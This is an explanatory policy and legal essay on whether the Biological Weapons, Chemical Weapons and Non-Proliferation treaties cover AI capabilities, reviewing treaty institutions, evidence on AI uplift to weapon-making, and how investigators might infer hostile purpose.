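# Adapting the Biological Weapons, Chemical Weapons and Non-Proliferation Treaties to Cover AI Capabilities

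## The three treaties and the AI capabilities that concern their members

Most international law on weapons of mass destruction is in three treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), opened for signature in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans biological and toxin weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), opened for signature in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, limits the number of states that may hold nuclear weapons. All three predate modern artificial intelligence, and none mentions it. Governments and researchers now ask whether AI systems make these weapons easier to design, build or use, and whether the treaties cover such help. Proposals for adapting the treaties range from agreeing on how to interpret the existing text to formally amending it. Their prospects depend heavily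 on each treaty's institutions, which differ greatly, and on how much AI adds to the danger, which is still disputed.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Members of the BWC, known as states parties, agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins that lack a peaceful justification, or weapons and equipment for delivering them. They may not help anyone else acquire such weapons, and they must prohibit and prevent the same activities at home. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs counts 189 states parties in its *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified the treaty, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI gives 190 in *Biological weapons and health security threats*, but the UN figure fits better with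 the official record, which shows Comoros joining as the 188th party in February 2025 and Kiribati joining later.

No international organisation implements this ban, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025). The unit is part of the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Members created it in 2006 to support their meetings and handle their reports, and in 2022 they agreed to enlarge it from three staff to four. The sums involved are small. UNODA estimates that Israel would owe 11,922 dollars if it joined, and Chad would owe 64 dollars.

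The BWC also has no inspectors. Since the late 1980s its members have exchanged annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, on their high-security laboratories, disease outbreaks, biological defence programmes, past weapons work and vaccine plants. As of September 2025, the most reports sent in any year was 113, so about two in five members sent nothing even in the best year. A state that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, as the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* points out, and the Council has never opened one.

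### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The CWC prohibits the development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and it requires members to destroy any they hold. Only four states are not members: Israel, which has signed the convention, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which have not. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an independent body in The Hague, carries out the convention and checks compliance.

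Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their relevant chemicals and plants, and inspectors visit to check that the declarations are accurate. Laboratories that pass the OPCW's proficiency tests analyse the samples. The OPCW, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), reported 3,518 chemical weapons inspections and 4,891 industry inspections between 1997 and August 2025, the latter in more than 80 countries. Members had by then destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons they had declared, and the United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

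Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, guide this routine work. Schedule 1 holds toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 holds chemicals with some legitimate uses that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 holds those it makes in bulk. A chemical's schedule affects what members must declare and with whom they may trade it.

The CWC also lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. No state has ever requested one. Inspection has limits even when a state admits the inspectors. In January 2016 the OPCW verified that Syria's declared chemical weapons had all been destroyed, but it could never confirm that the declaration was complete. It also documented chemical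 attacks that took place after Syria joined the treaty, and attributed some of them to the Syrian armed forces.

### The general purpose criterion

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention define what they ban by its purpose rather than by a list of substances, because the same material often has both peaceful and hostile uses. Specialists call this dual use. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water but has also killed people as a weapon.

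The CWC defines toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) as chemical weapons unless they are intended for purposes the treaty permits. This exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this rule by its usual name, the general purpose criterion. The test is partly subjective (what the holder intends) and partly objective (whether the type and amount of material fit the claimed purpose). A water company can therefore keep tanks of chlorine, but a military unit can't fill shells with it.

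The BWC has a similar rule. It covers any biological agent or toxin, "whatever their origin or method of production", if a state holds a type or quantity that has no medical, protective or other peaceful justification. A laboratory may keep a dangerous pathogen for vaccine research, but only in the amounts the research requires.

With this drafting, the ban already applies to any new toxin, including one invented with a computer, without anyone having to add it to a list. But the schedules cover only the chemicals and chemical families they describe, so a new poison can be prohibited and still escape routine declaration. Purpose is also much harder to observe than a molecule. The criterion applies to agents, chemicals and equipment, and whether it also covers a digital design or an AI model that has produced nothing physical is a separate legal question.

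### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Unlike the other two treaties, the NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and lets them keep their arsenals for the time being, while every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, all parties may use nuclear energy peacefully, and all undertake to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists 191 parties, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 in a way that other states still contest. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

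The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna does the checking through safeguards, which involve tracking nuclear material and inspecting facilities to confirm that the material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field. The depth of the checking varies. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, 137 had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and locations. For 75 of those, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For most of the rest, it could conclude this only about the material the state had declared.

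The five nuclear-weapon states are largely outside this system because the IAEA inspects only selected facilities that they volunteer. Three of the other parties had no comprehensive agreement in force at the end of 2024. Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force, according to the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026), leaving only Equatorial Guinea without one.

Inspectors also need a state's cooperation, which the state can withdraw. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement to the IAEA's board, objects that Iran has kept the agency out of every site except the Bushehr power plant. As a result, the agency could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about Iranian material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

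The Biological Weapons Convention, which covers the field where concern about AI is most acute, has a staff of four and no inspectors. The OPCW and the IAEA have inspectors and long experience using them, but only to check things that can be weighed, sampled or sealed. Neither agency has a routine for inspecting computer files such as AI models.

### Review conferences and consensus

Members examine how each treaty is working at review conferences, normally every five years. These conferences matter most for the BWC, because no standing organisation takes decisions between them. The ninth BWC conference met in 2022, and the tenth must meet no later than 2027. The 2022 conference set up a Working Group, open to all BWC members, to develop measures for strengthening the convention. Its seven topics include scientific developments, compliance and verification, and it may recommend legally binding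 measures.

The group must adopt its report by consensus, so one government's objection can hold up the other 188. SIPRI reports that the group spent 2025 drafting concrete text, but procedural deadlock at the end of the year prevented it from adopting a final substantive report.

NPT conferences have done no better. Those of 2015 and 2022 ended without a substantive outcome document, so when the parties met again in 2026, the last action plan they had agreed was from 2010. None of the three preparatory meetings from 2023 to 2025 produced an agreed substantive result, and in 2023 Russia and Iran objected even to listing the chair's factual summary as a working paper. CWC members can reach decisions more easily, since they can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails.

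### General AI models as advisers

Discussions of AI at treaty meetings often treat several worries as one, though they have little in common technically. The worry that gets the most attention concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. The fear is that someone who wants a biological or chemical weapon but lacks the training to make one could get expert advice from such a model, with as many follow-up questions as they need.

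A commentary from RAND, a US research institute, recounts how Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, raised this fear with officials at the White House complex in 2023. He brought a sealed container of test tubes whose contents, properly assembled, could cause a deadly pandemic, and said that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The demonstration made an impression, but most of the difficulty lies in assembling the contents properly. That takes what biologists call tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing a procedure repeatedly and cannot easily get from a text.

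Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) have since tested that difficulty in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a gene-delivery virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (the filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

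Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with internet access only (6.6%). A gap that small could easily arise by chance. The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner, and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the procedures. In an analysis added after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

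Participants with and without access to the models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, those with access found the models less useful, while those without became more convinced that they were missing something. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences when a task required exact ones, and a novice was unlikely to notice.

These results should give a treaty negotiator some reassurance, but less than the headline figures suggest. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial suggests that a very large effect is unlikely, at least for those models and users, but it cannot rule out a smaller one. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps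 into one continuous project. The most important limitation is that the trial tested models from mid-2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived when the trial was already more than half over, and developers have released several generations since. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

A null result for undergraduates also doesn't show whether the models would help a state weapons programme, which matters because the BWC and CWC bind states. A state that wanted a secret programme would employ trained scientists. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may gain more from the same models than novices do, since they can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next.

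Developers have reached more cautious judgements about their own products. They set capability thresholds in advance and tighten safeguards when a model may have crossed one. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies acted as a precaution and did not claim to have demonstrated the danger. The trial's participants had access to Claude Opus 4. The trial did not find a significant benefit to novices, but this is compatible with Anthropic's judgement because the trial was underpowered and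 Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out such a benefit.

Opinion therefore remains divided. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior US policymakers, says in *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance across the whole process of engineering a pathogen. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) reports a more sceptical view from a February 2024 meeting in Trieste, where 38 participants from 32 countries simulated a scientific advisory body for the BWC. They noted that AI tools produce digital outputs, which still take laboratories, equipment and skilled people to turn into biological material. They knew of no reported attempt to develop an AI-enabled biological weapon. Their view of what the models could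 do is now dated, but their point about laboratories has held up better, and the 2025 trial lends it some support.

### Design tools for biology and chemistry

Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein structures or genetic sequences, that predict how a biological structure will behave or propose new ones. Most people who use them for research want better medicines, but the tools might also help a specialist make a new biological agent. This is a separate concern from the risk that a chatbot might help an amateur reproduce a known agent.

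The Trieste participants singled out protein design as immediately relevant to the BWC, because tools that design proteins as drugs could also design toxic ones. They thought AI might also help alter known pathogens so that they cross between species. But they noted that protein design tools did not scale up to systems as complex as viruses and microbes, and that biologists had struggled for some twenty years to build truly novel organisms that remain stable.

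In early 2024, experts judged that the AI tools of the day could not design whole, working viral genomes, but that limit did not last long. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models trained on genomes had written complete genetic sequences for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The team made and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. These viruses are among the simplest known and cannot infect humans. The researchers also started from a well-studied natural template, and skilled people in a good laboratory had to find out which designs worked. The result is evidence that design has become easier for experts, but it provides little evidence of what anyone could do without them.

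In 2022, scientists at the US company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that a drug-discovery model had, in less than six hours, proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including known nerve agents. They synthesised none, so they did not establish how many of the unfamiliar ones would be as poisonous as predicted, or whether a chemist could make them at all. The CWC's general purpose criterion would cover every one of these molecules if someone meant to use it as a weapon, but inspectors and customs officers work largely from lists, and no list could include all the unfamiliar molecules that such a model can generate.

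The same tools can also be used for defence. The Trieste group mentioned vaccine development, early warning of outbreaks, tracing an attack to its source and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These peaceful uses are a large part of why many BWC members resist broad restrictions, since the convention also obliges them to facilitate the exchange of biological technology for peaceful purposes.

### Automated and remotely operated laboratories

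If a lack of hands-on skill is the main obstacle for would-be weapon makers, machines that supply that skill deserve attention. Robotic laboratories already carry out routine experiments, and some commercial ones accept customers' instructions over the internet. An AI system could plan an experiment, send the instructions, read the results and adjust the next round. SIPRI lists laboratory automation, along with AI and synthetic biology, among the advances making the life sciences faster and more accessible. Hong and colleagues caution that their modest results may not carry over to language models connected to automated equipment.

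The evidence on laboratory automation is thinner than for chatbots or design tools. The Trieste participants doubted that robots simply remove the need for expertise, because somebody has to program the machines and keep them running, which replaces one set of skills with another. A customer of a remote laboratory, however, can leave that work to the operator's staff. The operator is a natural point of control because it sees the orders and can refuse them. Remote work also divides responsibility among countries, since the customer, the AI developer, the server and the robot may be in four different ones, and the BWC leaves each state to control what happens under its own jurisdiction.

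### AI in nuclear command and control

The main nuclear concern is the use of AI in command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which a state monitors threats and authorises and launches its nuclear weapons. Chatbot advice on building a weapon is less of a concern because it does not remove the need for highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, hard to make and subject to IAEA accounting. Militaries could use AI to sift satellite and radar data, assess whether an attack is under way or recommend a response. An error could present leaders with a false alarm. Even an accurate system might shorten the time leaders take to think, or encourage officers to defer to assessments they cannot check.

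There is almost no public evidence of how far this has gone, because the states involved keep the details secret. Outsiders cannot run a trial comparable to the one in biology. The concern also involves the states that the NPT already permits to have nuclear weapons, and the treaty's central rules cover who may possess those weapons, not how their owners operate them. In 2025 Mexico brought a resolution to the UN General Assembly on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The *NPT Briefing Book* records 118 votes in favour and nine against. Four of the five nuclear-weapon states voted against it: France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

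## What the existing wording already covers

The people who negotiated the three treaties had germs, gases and bombs in mind, so whether the wording also covers AI is a question of treaty interpretation. In *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, Alexanian, Berman and colleagues (2026) examine a similar case: DNA that companies make to order from a digital file, which nobody could buy in 1972. They start from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires states to read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of its purpose. Under a principle called evolutionary interpretation, general terms can cover later inventions. Alexanian and colleagues add that international law applies to new technologies unless a treaty expressly excludes them, citing the International Court of Justice's 1996 finding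 that the law on the use of force applies to all weapons, whatever the technology. They conclude that the BWC and the CWC both cover synthetic DNA.

By that reasoning, both conventions treat a pathogen or nerve agent designed with AI like any other. It is harder to say whether they cover the AI itself. Synthetic DNA is a physical material that can become part of a pathogen, whereas a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine its answers), its training examples and the advice it gives are all data. Lawyers can stretch "biological agent" to cover new kinds of biology, but a computer file is not biological.

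### Agents, equipment and development under the BWC

Under Article I of the BWC, states must never "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins that lack a peaceful justification (text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative). The same ban covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use" those agents or toxins in war or for other hostile purposes.

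Model weights, training data and advice are not biological agents. Neither is a genome sequence on a disk, because it only describes an organism that somebody still has to make. The closest thing to a counterargument is that past review conferences agreed that Article I covers the components of agents, and someone might call the sequence a component. University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* cites a report in which the US National Academies found that AI tools do not necessarily make it easier to turn a digital design into a physical organism. That finding is about technology, but it supports distinguishing the design from the agent in law as well.

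The words "designed to use" narrow the equipment clause. A sprayer uses an agent, but a model that proposes a new toxin helps somebody make one, and the clause doesn't mention equipment for making agents. The clause would cover AI software that steers a drone and times the release of a pathogen, because the software would be part of a means of delivery. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) takes a broader approach from the law of armed conflict, under which states review new weapons by their effects. It argues that a model's architecture and computing power don't make it a weapon, but that it can become one if someone intentionally develops, modifies or deploys it for military effect. This works well as a test of whether an army may use a system, but is less useful for the BWC, whose drafters wrote a specific list.

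The verb "develop" is a better basis for covering AI. A state that has a model design a pathogen for its weapons programme is developing that pathogen, whether or not the model counts as equipment. Like a microscope in a weapons laboratory, the model is legal to own but contributes to an illegal activity. It is hard to say how early development begins, because Article I doesn't mention research and the convention doesn't define where research ends.

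Article III contains two bans that differ in scope. The first forbids states to transfer prohibited items "to any recipient whatsoever", which includes terrorists as well as governments, but it applies only to the agents, weapons and equipment in Article I. The second forbids states to assist, encourage or induce others "in any way" to manufacture or acquire those items. That wording is broad enough to include software, data and advice. However, the text quoted by Alexanian and colleagues names the recipients as states, groups of states and international organisations, so, read literally, the assistance ban does not cover help to a private person.

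### Chemicals, devices and assistance under the CWC

Article II of the CWC defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Chemical weapons include such chemicals and their precursors, the munitions that release them, and equipment made specifically for use with those munitions. Software that controls the release of a nerve agent from a bomb could count as such equipment, but a model that invents a molecule or plans its synthesis could not, for much the same reason as under the BWC.

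The CWC's other prohibitions go further. Article I, as reproduced on PacLII, an online database of Pacific islands law, bans developing chemical weapons and making "any military preparations" to use them. An army that used an ordinary commercial chatbot to plan a gas attack would break that rule. States also promise never to assist "in any way, anyone" to do what the convention prohibits a state from doing, and "anyone" includes a terrorist group or a lone chemist.

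The same conduct can have different legal consequences under the CWC and the BWC. Suppose an intelligence agency gives a militant group a model that helps it make weapons. If the group wants nerve agent, the agency's state has plainly breached the CWC. If it wants anthrax, the state can point out that BWC Article III prohibits assistance to other states and does not mention militants. Other governments would reply, probably correctly, that this reading defeats the convention's purpose, but they would have to rely on that purpose against the wording of the article.

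Neither convention specifies whether a state must know what a recipient intends before its help counts as assistance. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state that helps another break the law is responsible only if it knows the circumstances. Applying a similar requirement to the conventions would protect most suppliers of general-purpose AI.

### What "manufacture" means in the NPT

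Article I of the NPT, quoted in Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, prohibits the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. It also prohibits them from helping a non-nuclear state "in any way" to manufacture or acquire such weapons. Article II prohibits non-nuclear states from manufacturing or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons, and from seeking or receiving any assistance in manufacturing them. Article III requires these states to accept safeguards.

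A model is not a nuclear weapon, so these rules could cover it as a form of assistance or as part of manufacture. A nuclear-weapon state that gave another country its warhead test data to train a model would clearly be assisting that country, since hardly anyone but a weapon designer needs such data. If one non-nuclear state helped another, only the recipient would clearly break these rules. Article III restricts all parties' exports of nuclear material and specialised equipment, but these would not normally include a model.

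The meaning of "manufacture" is harder to establish. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, notes that the NPT neither defines a nuclear weapon nor specifies what evidence would show that a state is trying to make one. The usual guide is an explanation that William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in July 1968. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kerr, 2009), a report for the US Congress, reprints it in full.

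Foster repeated what American negotiators had told other governments during the treaty talks. The United States thought it impossible to write a comprehensive definition and offered a test of purpose instead. Facts indicating that an activity was meant to acquire a nuclear explosive "would tend to show non-compliance". His examples were building an experimental or prototype device and producing components that could be relevant only to such a device. He said the United States would not consider certain other activities violations in themselves, including enriching uranium for a peaceful programme under safeguards and researching metallic plutonium as part of safeguarded reactor development. Safeguards would help to allay suspicion, he added, but would not settle whether an activity complied with the treaty.

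This was one government's account, given to its own legislature after the treaty had opened for signature. However, Arms Control Wonk (2008), a specialist blog, reports that negotiators agreed on these criteria after a long debate over "manufacture", and it cites the arms control scholar Josef Goldblat's view that nobody has challenged them. There is less agreement on how to apply them.

### Six test cases

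| Case | Most defensible verdict | Strongest contrary reading |
|---|---|---|
| A state trains a model for an offensive biological or chemical programme | Breach of the BWC or CWC, as development of a weapon | Training a model is research, which neither convention prohibits |
| A state gives such a model to another state | Breach of the BWC or CWC, as assistance | The donor shared dual-use technology for peaceful purposes |
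| A company publishes an open-weight biological design tool | No breach by the company or, normally, by its state | A state that knowingly allows the release assists every weapons programme that downloads it |
| A chatbot helps an individual make a weapon | No breach by the company; the state answers for its own laws and conduct | A state that leaves a known danger unregulated has failed to prevent it |
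| A non-nuclear state designs a warhead with AI, without nuclear material | Probably a breach of NPT Article II, if others can show the purpose | Designing is not manufacturing |
| A nuclear state automates part of its launch decision | No breach of the NPT | The software is a "recipient" of control over the weapon |

A state that trains a model for a weapons programme gains little by calling the work research. The aim stated in the BWC's preamble is to "exclude completely" the use of biological agents as weapons, and a rule that let a state perfect its design system until it began producing an agent would defeat that aim. The argument is weaker for earlier stages of work. Data on which mutations help a virus to spread are also useful to vaccine designers, so a state that has only gathered training data has probably not developed anything, unless its plans or orders show that the data were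 meant for weapons.

When one state gives such a model to another, the BWC's ban on assistance applies, but its ban on transfer doesn't, because the model is not one of the items in Article I. A design tool helps a state to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" a weapon, because a state can't manufacture an agent it can't design, though the recipient might object that such help falls short of the wording. Claiming peaceful cooperation is a better defence, because the BWC encourages states to exchange scientific information and equipment. That defence fails if the donor knew about the weapons programme, but a breach is hard to prove if the donor's knowledge is in doubt.

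Nuclear suppliers have long had the same argument. Teaching slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) quote a permissive reading of the NPT, under which suppliers may withhold knowledge, materials or equipment only once it is clear that the recipient will use them for weapons. On that reading, Article I would rarely stop a nuclear-weapon state from exporting a capable model to a country that kept its plans secret.

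The case of the open-weight design tool is different because no government has acted. The treaties bind states, and a company's conduct counts as its state's own only in special circumstances, such as when the company acts on the state's instructions. The company also has no hostile purpose and offers the tool to everybody. The argument that releasing the tool breaches the CWC still has some force, because "everybody" includes governments with secret programmes and the CWC bans assistance to anyone in any way. But if the ban were read that broadly, it would also cover journals that publish chemistry papers. The argument would be stronger against a government that released a model itself after its own tests had shown that the model significantly helped weapon makers.

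If a chatbot helps an individual make a weapon, the treaties impose no direct duty on the individual or the developer. Both conventions oblige states to prohibit and prevent such activities by people under their jurisdiction. How much AI regulation this duty requires is a question about national law. If one criminal succeeded, that wouldn't prove the state had breached its duty, just as a murder doesn't prove that a state failed to outlaw murder. A state that knew of a specific danger and did nothing would have a weaker defense.

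#### The warhead designer

A non-nuclear state that designs a warhead with AI is the hardest case for Foster's explanation, because both of his examples involve making physical objects and this state has made none. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on developing, producing, manufacturing, or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons* explains that the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans development by name. The BWC and CWC, which also came after the NPT, do the same. A lawyer for the accused state would argue that the NPT's drafters could have written "develop" but chose "manufacture".

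But Foster's wider test was the purpose of the activity, and he offered the prototype and the components only as illustrations. Designing a warhead has no obvious civilian purpose. The US government has read Article II broadly for decades. In a statement reproduced in New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, it maintained that non-nuclear states must refrain from activities designed to develop a nuclear weapons capability. The treaty also bans seeking "any assistance" in manufacture, without specifying who provides it. A government that asked a foreign company's chatbot to help it design a bomb would arguably be seeking assistance, even if the chatbot refused.

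The activity is probably a breach, but the IAEA might never find it. In a 2005 interview that Kerr quotes, Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, said the IAEA had no "all-encompassing mandate" to search for computer studies of weapon design. In 2006 he reported that the agency's legal authority to pursue possible weapons work was limited without some connection to nuclear material. *Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) require its non-nuclear-weapon members to permit inspection*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, takes a broader view of inspectors' powers. It argues that safeguards exist to verify the ban on manufacture, so states have agreed to inspections of activities they did not report. But it focuses on producing nuclear material and building bombs at secret sites, which leave traces that a warhead design on a server would not.

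The NPT also gives no institution the job of ruling on a breach. Kerr describes a US intelligence estimate that Iranian military entities had worked on nuclear weapons until 2003. He thought this work could have violated Article II, but as of 2009 the Security Council had not declared Iran in breach of the NPT. The Council acted instead on Iran's violations of its safeguards agreement, which concerned nuclear material and were easier to establish.

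#### The automated launch decision

The contrary reading in the launch case rests on Article I's ban on transferring "control" over nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever". A state arguably gives control away if software can launch a missile without a human decision. But "recipient" ordinarily means somebody else, such as another government or an armed group, whereas a state's own software remains its property and its responsibility. The argument would be stronger if a foreign contractor or an ally operated the system. Lawyers have argued for decades about what "control" means for US nuclear weapons stationed in allied countries, and the Nautilus Institute's paper calls the legality of that practice an intractable problem. But Article I is about who holds nuclear weapons, and the commitments some nuclear states have made to keep humans in control of launch decisions come from outside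 the treaty.

### How investigators infer purpose

In five of the six cases the verdict depends on a state's purpose, or at least on what it knew. Investigators can't observe a government's intentions, so they look for conduct that fits one purpose better than another. *What's Intent Got to Do With It?*, an article on the NPT, notes how little guidance exists on what counts as a peaceful purpose, and relies on American officials' lists of warning signs. Kerr gives one such list, from a 2005 State Department report. It includes undeclared facilities, front companies, more security than a civilian site needs, repeated safeguards violations that look deliberate, and a nuclear programme that makes little sense for peaceful purposes but a great deal of sense for weapons. The State Department used this approach to conclude that Iran had violated Article II, but some experts reject inferring a treaty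 violation from apparent intentions.

For biology, NTI published a more systematic proposal in November 2025, *The INTENT Framework* by Bijl, Cürük and Ding. It would score laboratories and production plants on four indicators. Technical risk covers dangerous agents held without justification or proper containment. Executive oversight covers leadership, training and biosafety committees. Negligence covers missing documents, risk assessments or staff vetting, and transparency covers willingness to accept audits and share methods. Each is scored from 1 (good practice) to 4 (serious concern), and the average places the facility in one of four tiers. Tier 4 means strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence, and could justify a formal investigation.

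The framework's central assumption is that missing safeguards can substitute for proof of intent. If an inspector finds no justification for the quantity of a pathogen in the freezer, no emergency plan and no screening of DNA orders, the inspector doesn't have to prove what the director intended. Bijl and colleagues also hope that graded scores will cause fewer diplomatic disputes than a finding of guilt, because a poor score isn't an accusation that a country is making weapons.

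That advantage is also a weakness, because a country can score high without intending to break the rules. Bijl and colleagues acknowledge that the framework blurs deliberate violations with carelessness, and that countries with less money may struggle to meet its standards. Conversely, a well-run weapons programme can score too low. Suppose a secret laboratory scores 4 for technical risk and 4 for transparency, but only 1 on the other two indicators because it keeps excellent records and trains its staff well. Its average is 2.5, halfway between the tier for probably peaceful work and the tier for clear violations. An investigator would do better to look at the separate scores and ask why a laboratory with such good records and training refuses visitors.

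The framework also rates facilities and includes no proposal to apply it to AI models, but some of its questions would carry over to a developer. An investigator could ask whether the developer tested the model for dangerous uses, who had access to it, and whether the training data fit the stated aim. If a military laboratory had trained a small model on lethality data and had no apparent medical project, that would suggest a weapons purpose.

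A general model reveals much less about its holder's purpose. Under the general purpose criterion, investigators can compare the types and quantities of material with the holder's explanation, and anyone holding tons of a nerve agent precursor needs a good one. The number of copies of a model's weights is less informative, because one copy can serve a university or a weapons programme, and making a thousand more costs almost nothing. The type of model reveals little more, because making safe drugs requires knowledge of toxicity. Scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had built their model to avoid toxicity, but it proposed 40,000 toxic molecules after they changed what the software rewarded.

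A model's purpose can also change after release. The developer of a general model may have no hostile aim while one user in a million does, and the evidence of that aim is in the user's questions and any further training, not in the original weights. Missing safeguards are also poor evidence of a hostile aim, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its restrictions for reasons that have nothing to do with weapons.

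Automation may weaken the physical clues as well. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its scientific advisers, warns that remote laboratories and a reduced need for hands-on expertise could alter the traditional signs of chemical weapons-related activity. If a programme needs fewer specialists and no building of its own, investigators have fewer people to interview and fewer places to visit. The group recommends developing new indicators of AI misuse. It also notes that people may misuse these tools through ignorance or by relying too heavily on their output, so even reliable evidence of misuse would not always indicate a hostile purpose.

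### Whether there is a legal gap

Specialists who agree on most of this still disagree about whether the law has a gap. Bijl and colleagues think the BWC's definition is sound. They argue that pathogens designed by AI, automated laboratories and language models that lower barriers to weapon making all lead to biological agents that the convention covers when somebody has a hostile purpose. The BWC lacks a way to establish that purpose. They concede that a broad definition leaves room for disputes. When Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, Denmark and the Netherlands responded that the BWC doesn't cover insects. States would surely also disagree about whether a set of model weights is a biological agent.

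*Redefining Biological Weapons* (Borkar, Kumar and Connors, 2025), also published by NTI, takes the opposite view and describes an "accountability vacuum". In one example, an attacker hacks a DNA synthesis company and alters a customer's harmless order so that the machine prints the genetic code for a toxin. Borkar, Kumar and Connors propose adding "digital systems, computer code" to the BWC's definition of a weapon. The definition covers things designed to use an agent, and they would extend it to things that "activate or enable" the agent's production.

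The BWC covers toxins whatever their method of production, which weakens the hacking example. Borkar and colleagues accept that the end product would be a biological weapon. Their wording would still make a real difference by banning the malicious code before it had produced anything. A hostile design tool would itself become a prohibited item, and the ban on transfers to "any recipient whatsoever" would apply to it. They also cite the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which halted vaccine production at the drug company Merck and caused more than 1.3 billion dollars in damage. They would treat deliberate disruption of this kind as a biological weapon even though no biological agent is involved. This would have the drawback of turning the BWC into a partial treaty on cyberattacks.

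The existing wording is therefore nearly sufficient to cover governments with a hostile purpose. The bans on development and assistance cover most of what the lists of agents and equipment omit. The clearest exceptions are that the BWC does not mention assistance to private groups and that the NPT uses the word "manufacture" but not "develop". Both weaknesses predate modern AI, but AI makes them matter more by increasing what people can do with information alone.

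Negotiators deliberately left private actors to national law, so the existence of companies that train powerful models isn't evidence that the drafting failed. As a result, the treaties protect only as well as each member's legislation does, and the developers of the most capable models are in a handful of countries.

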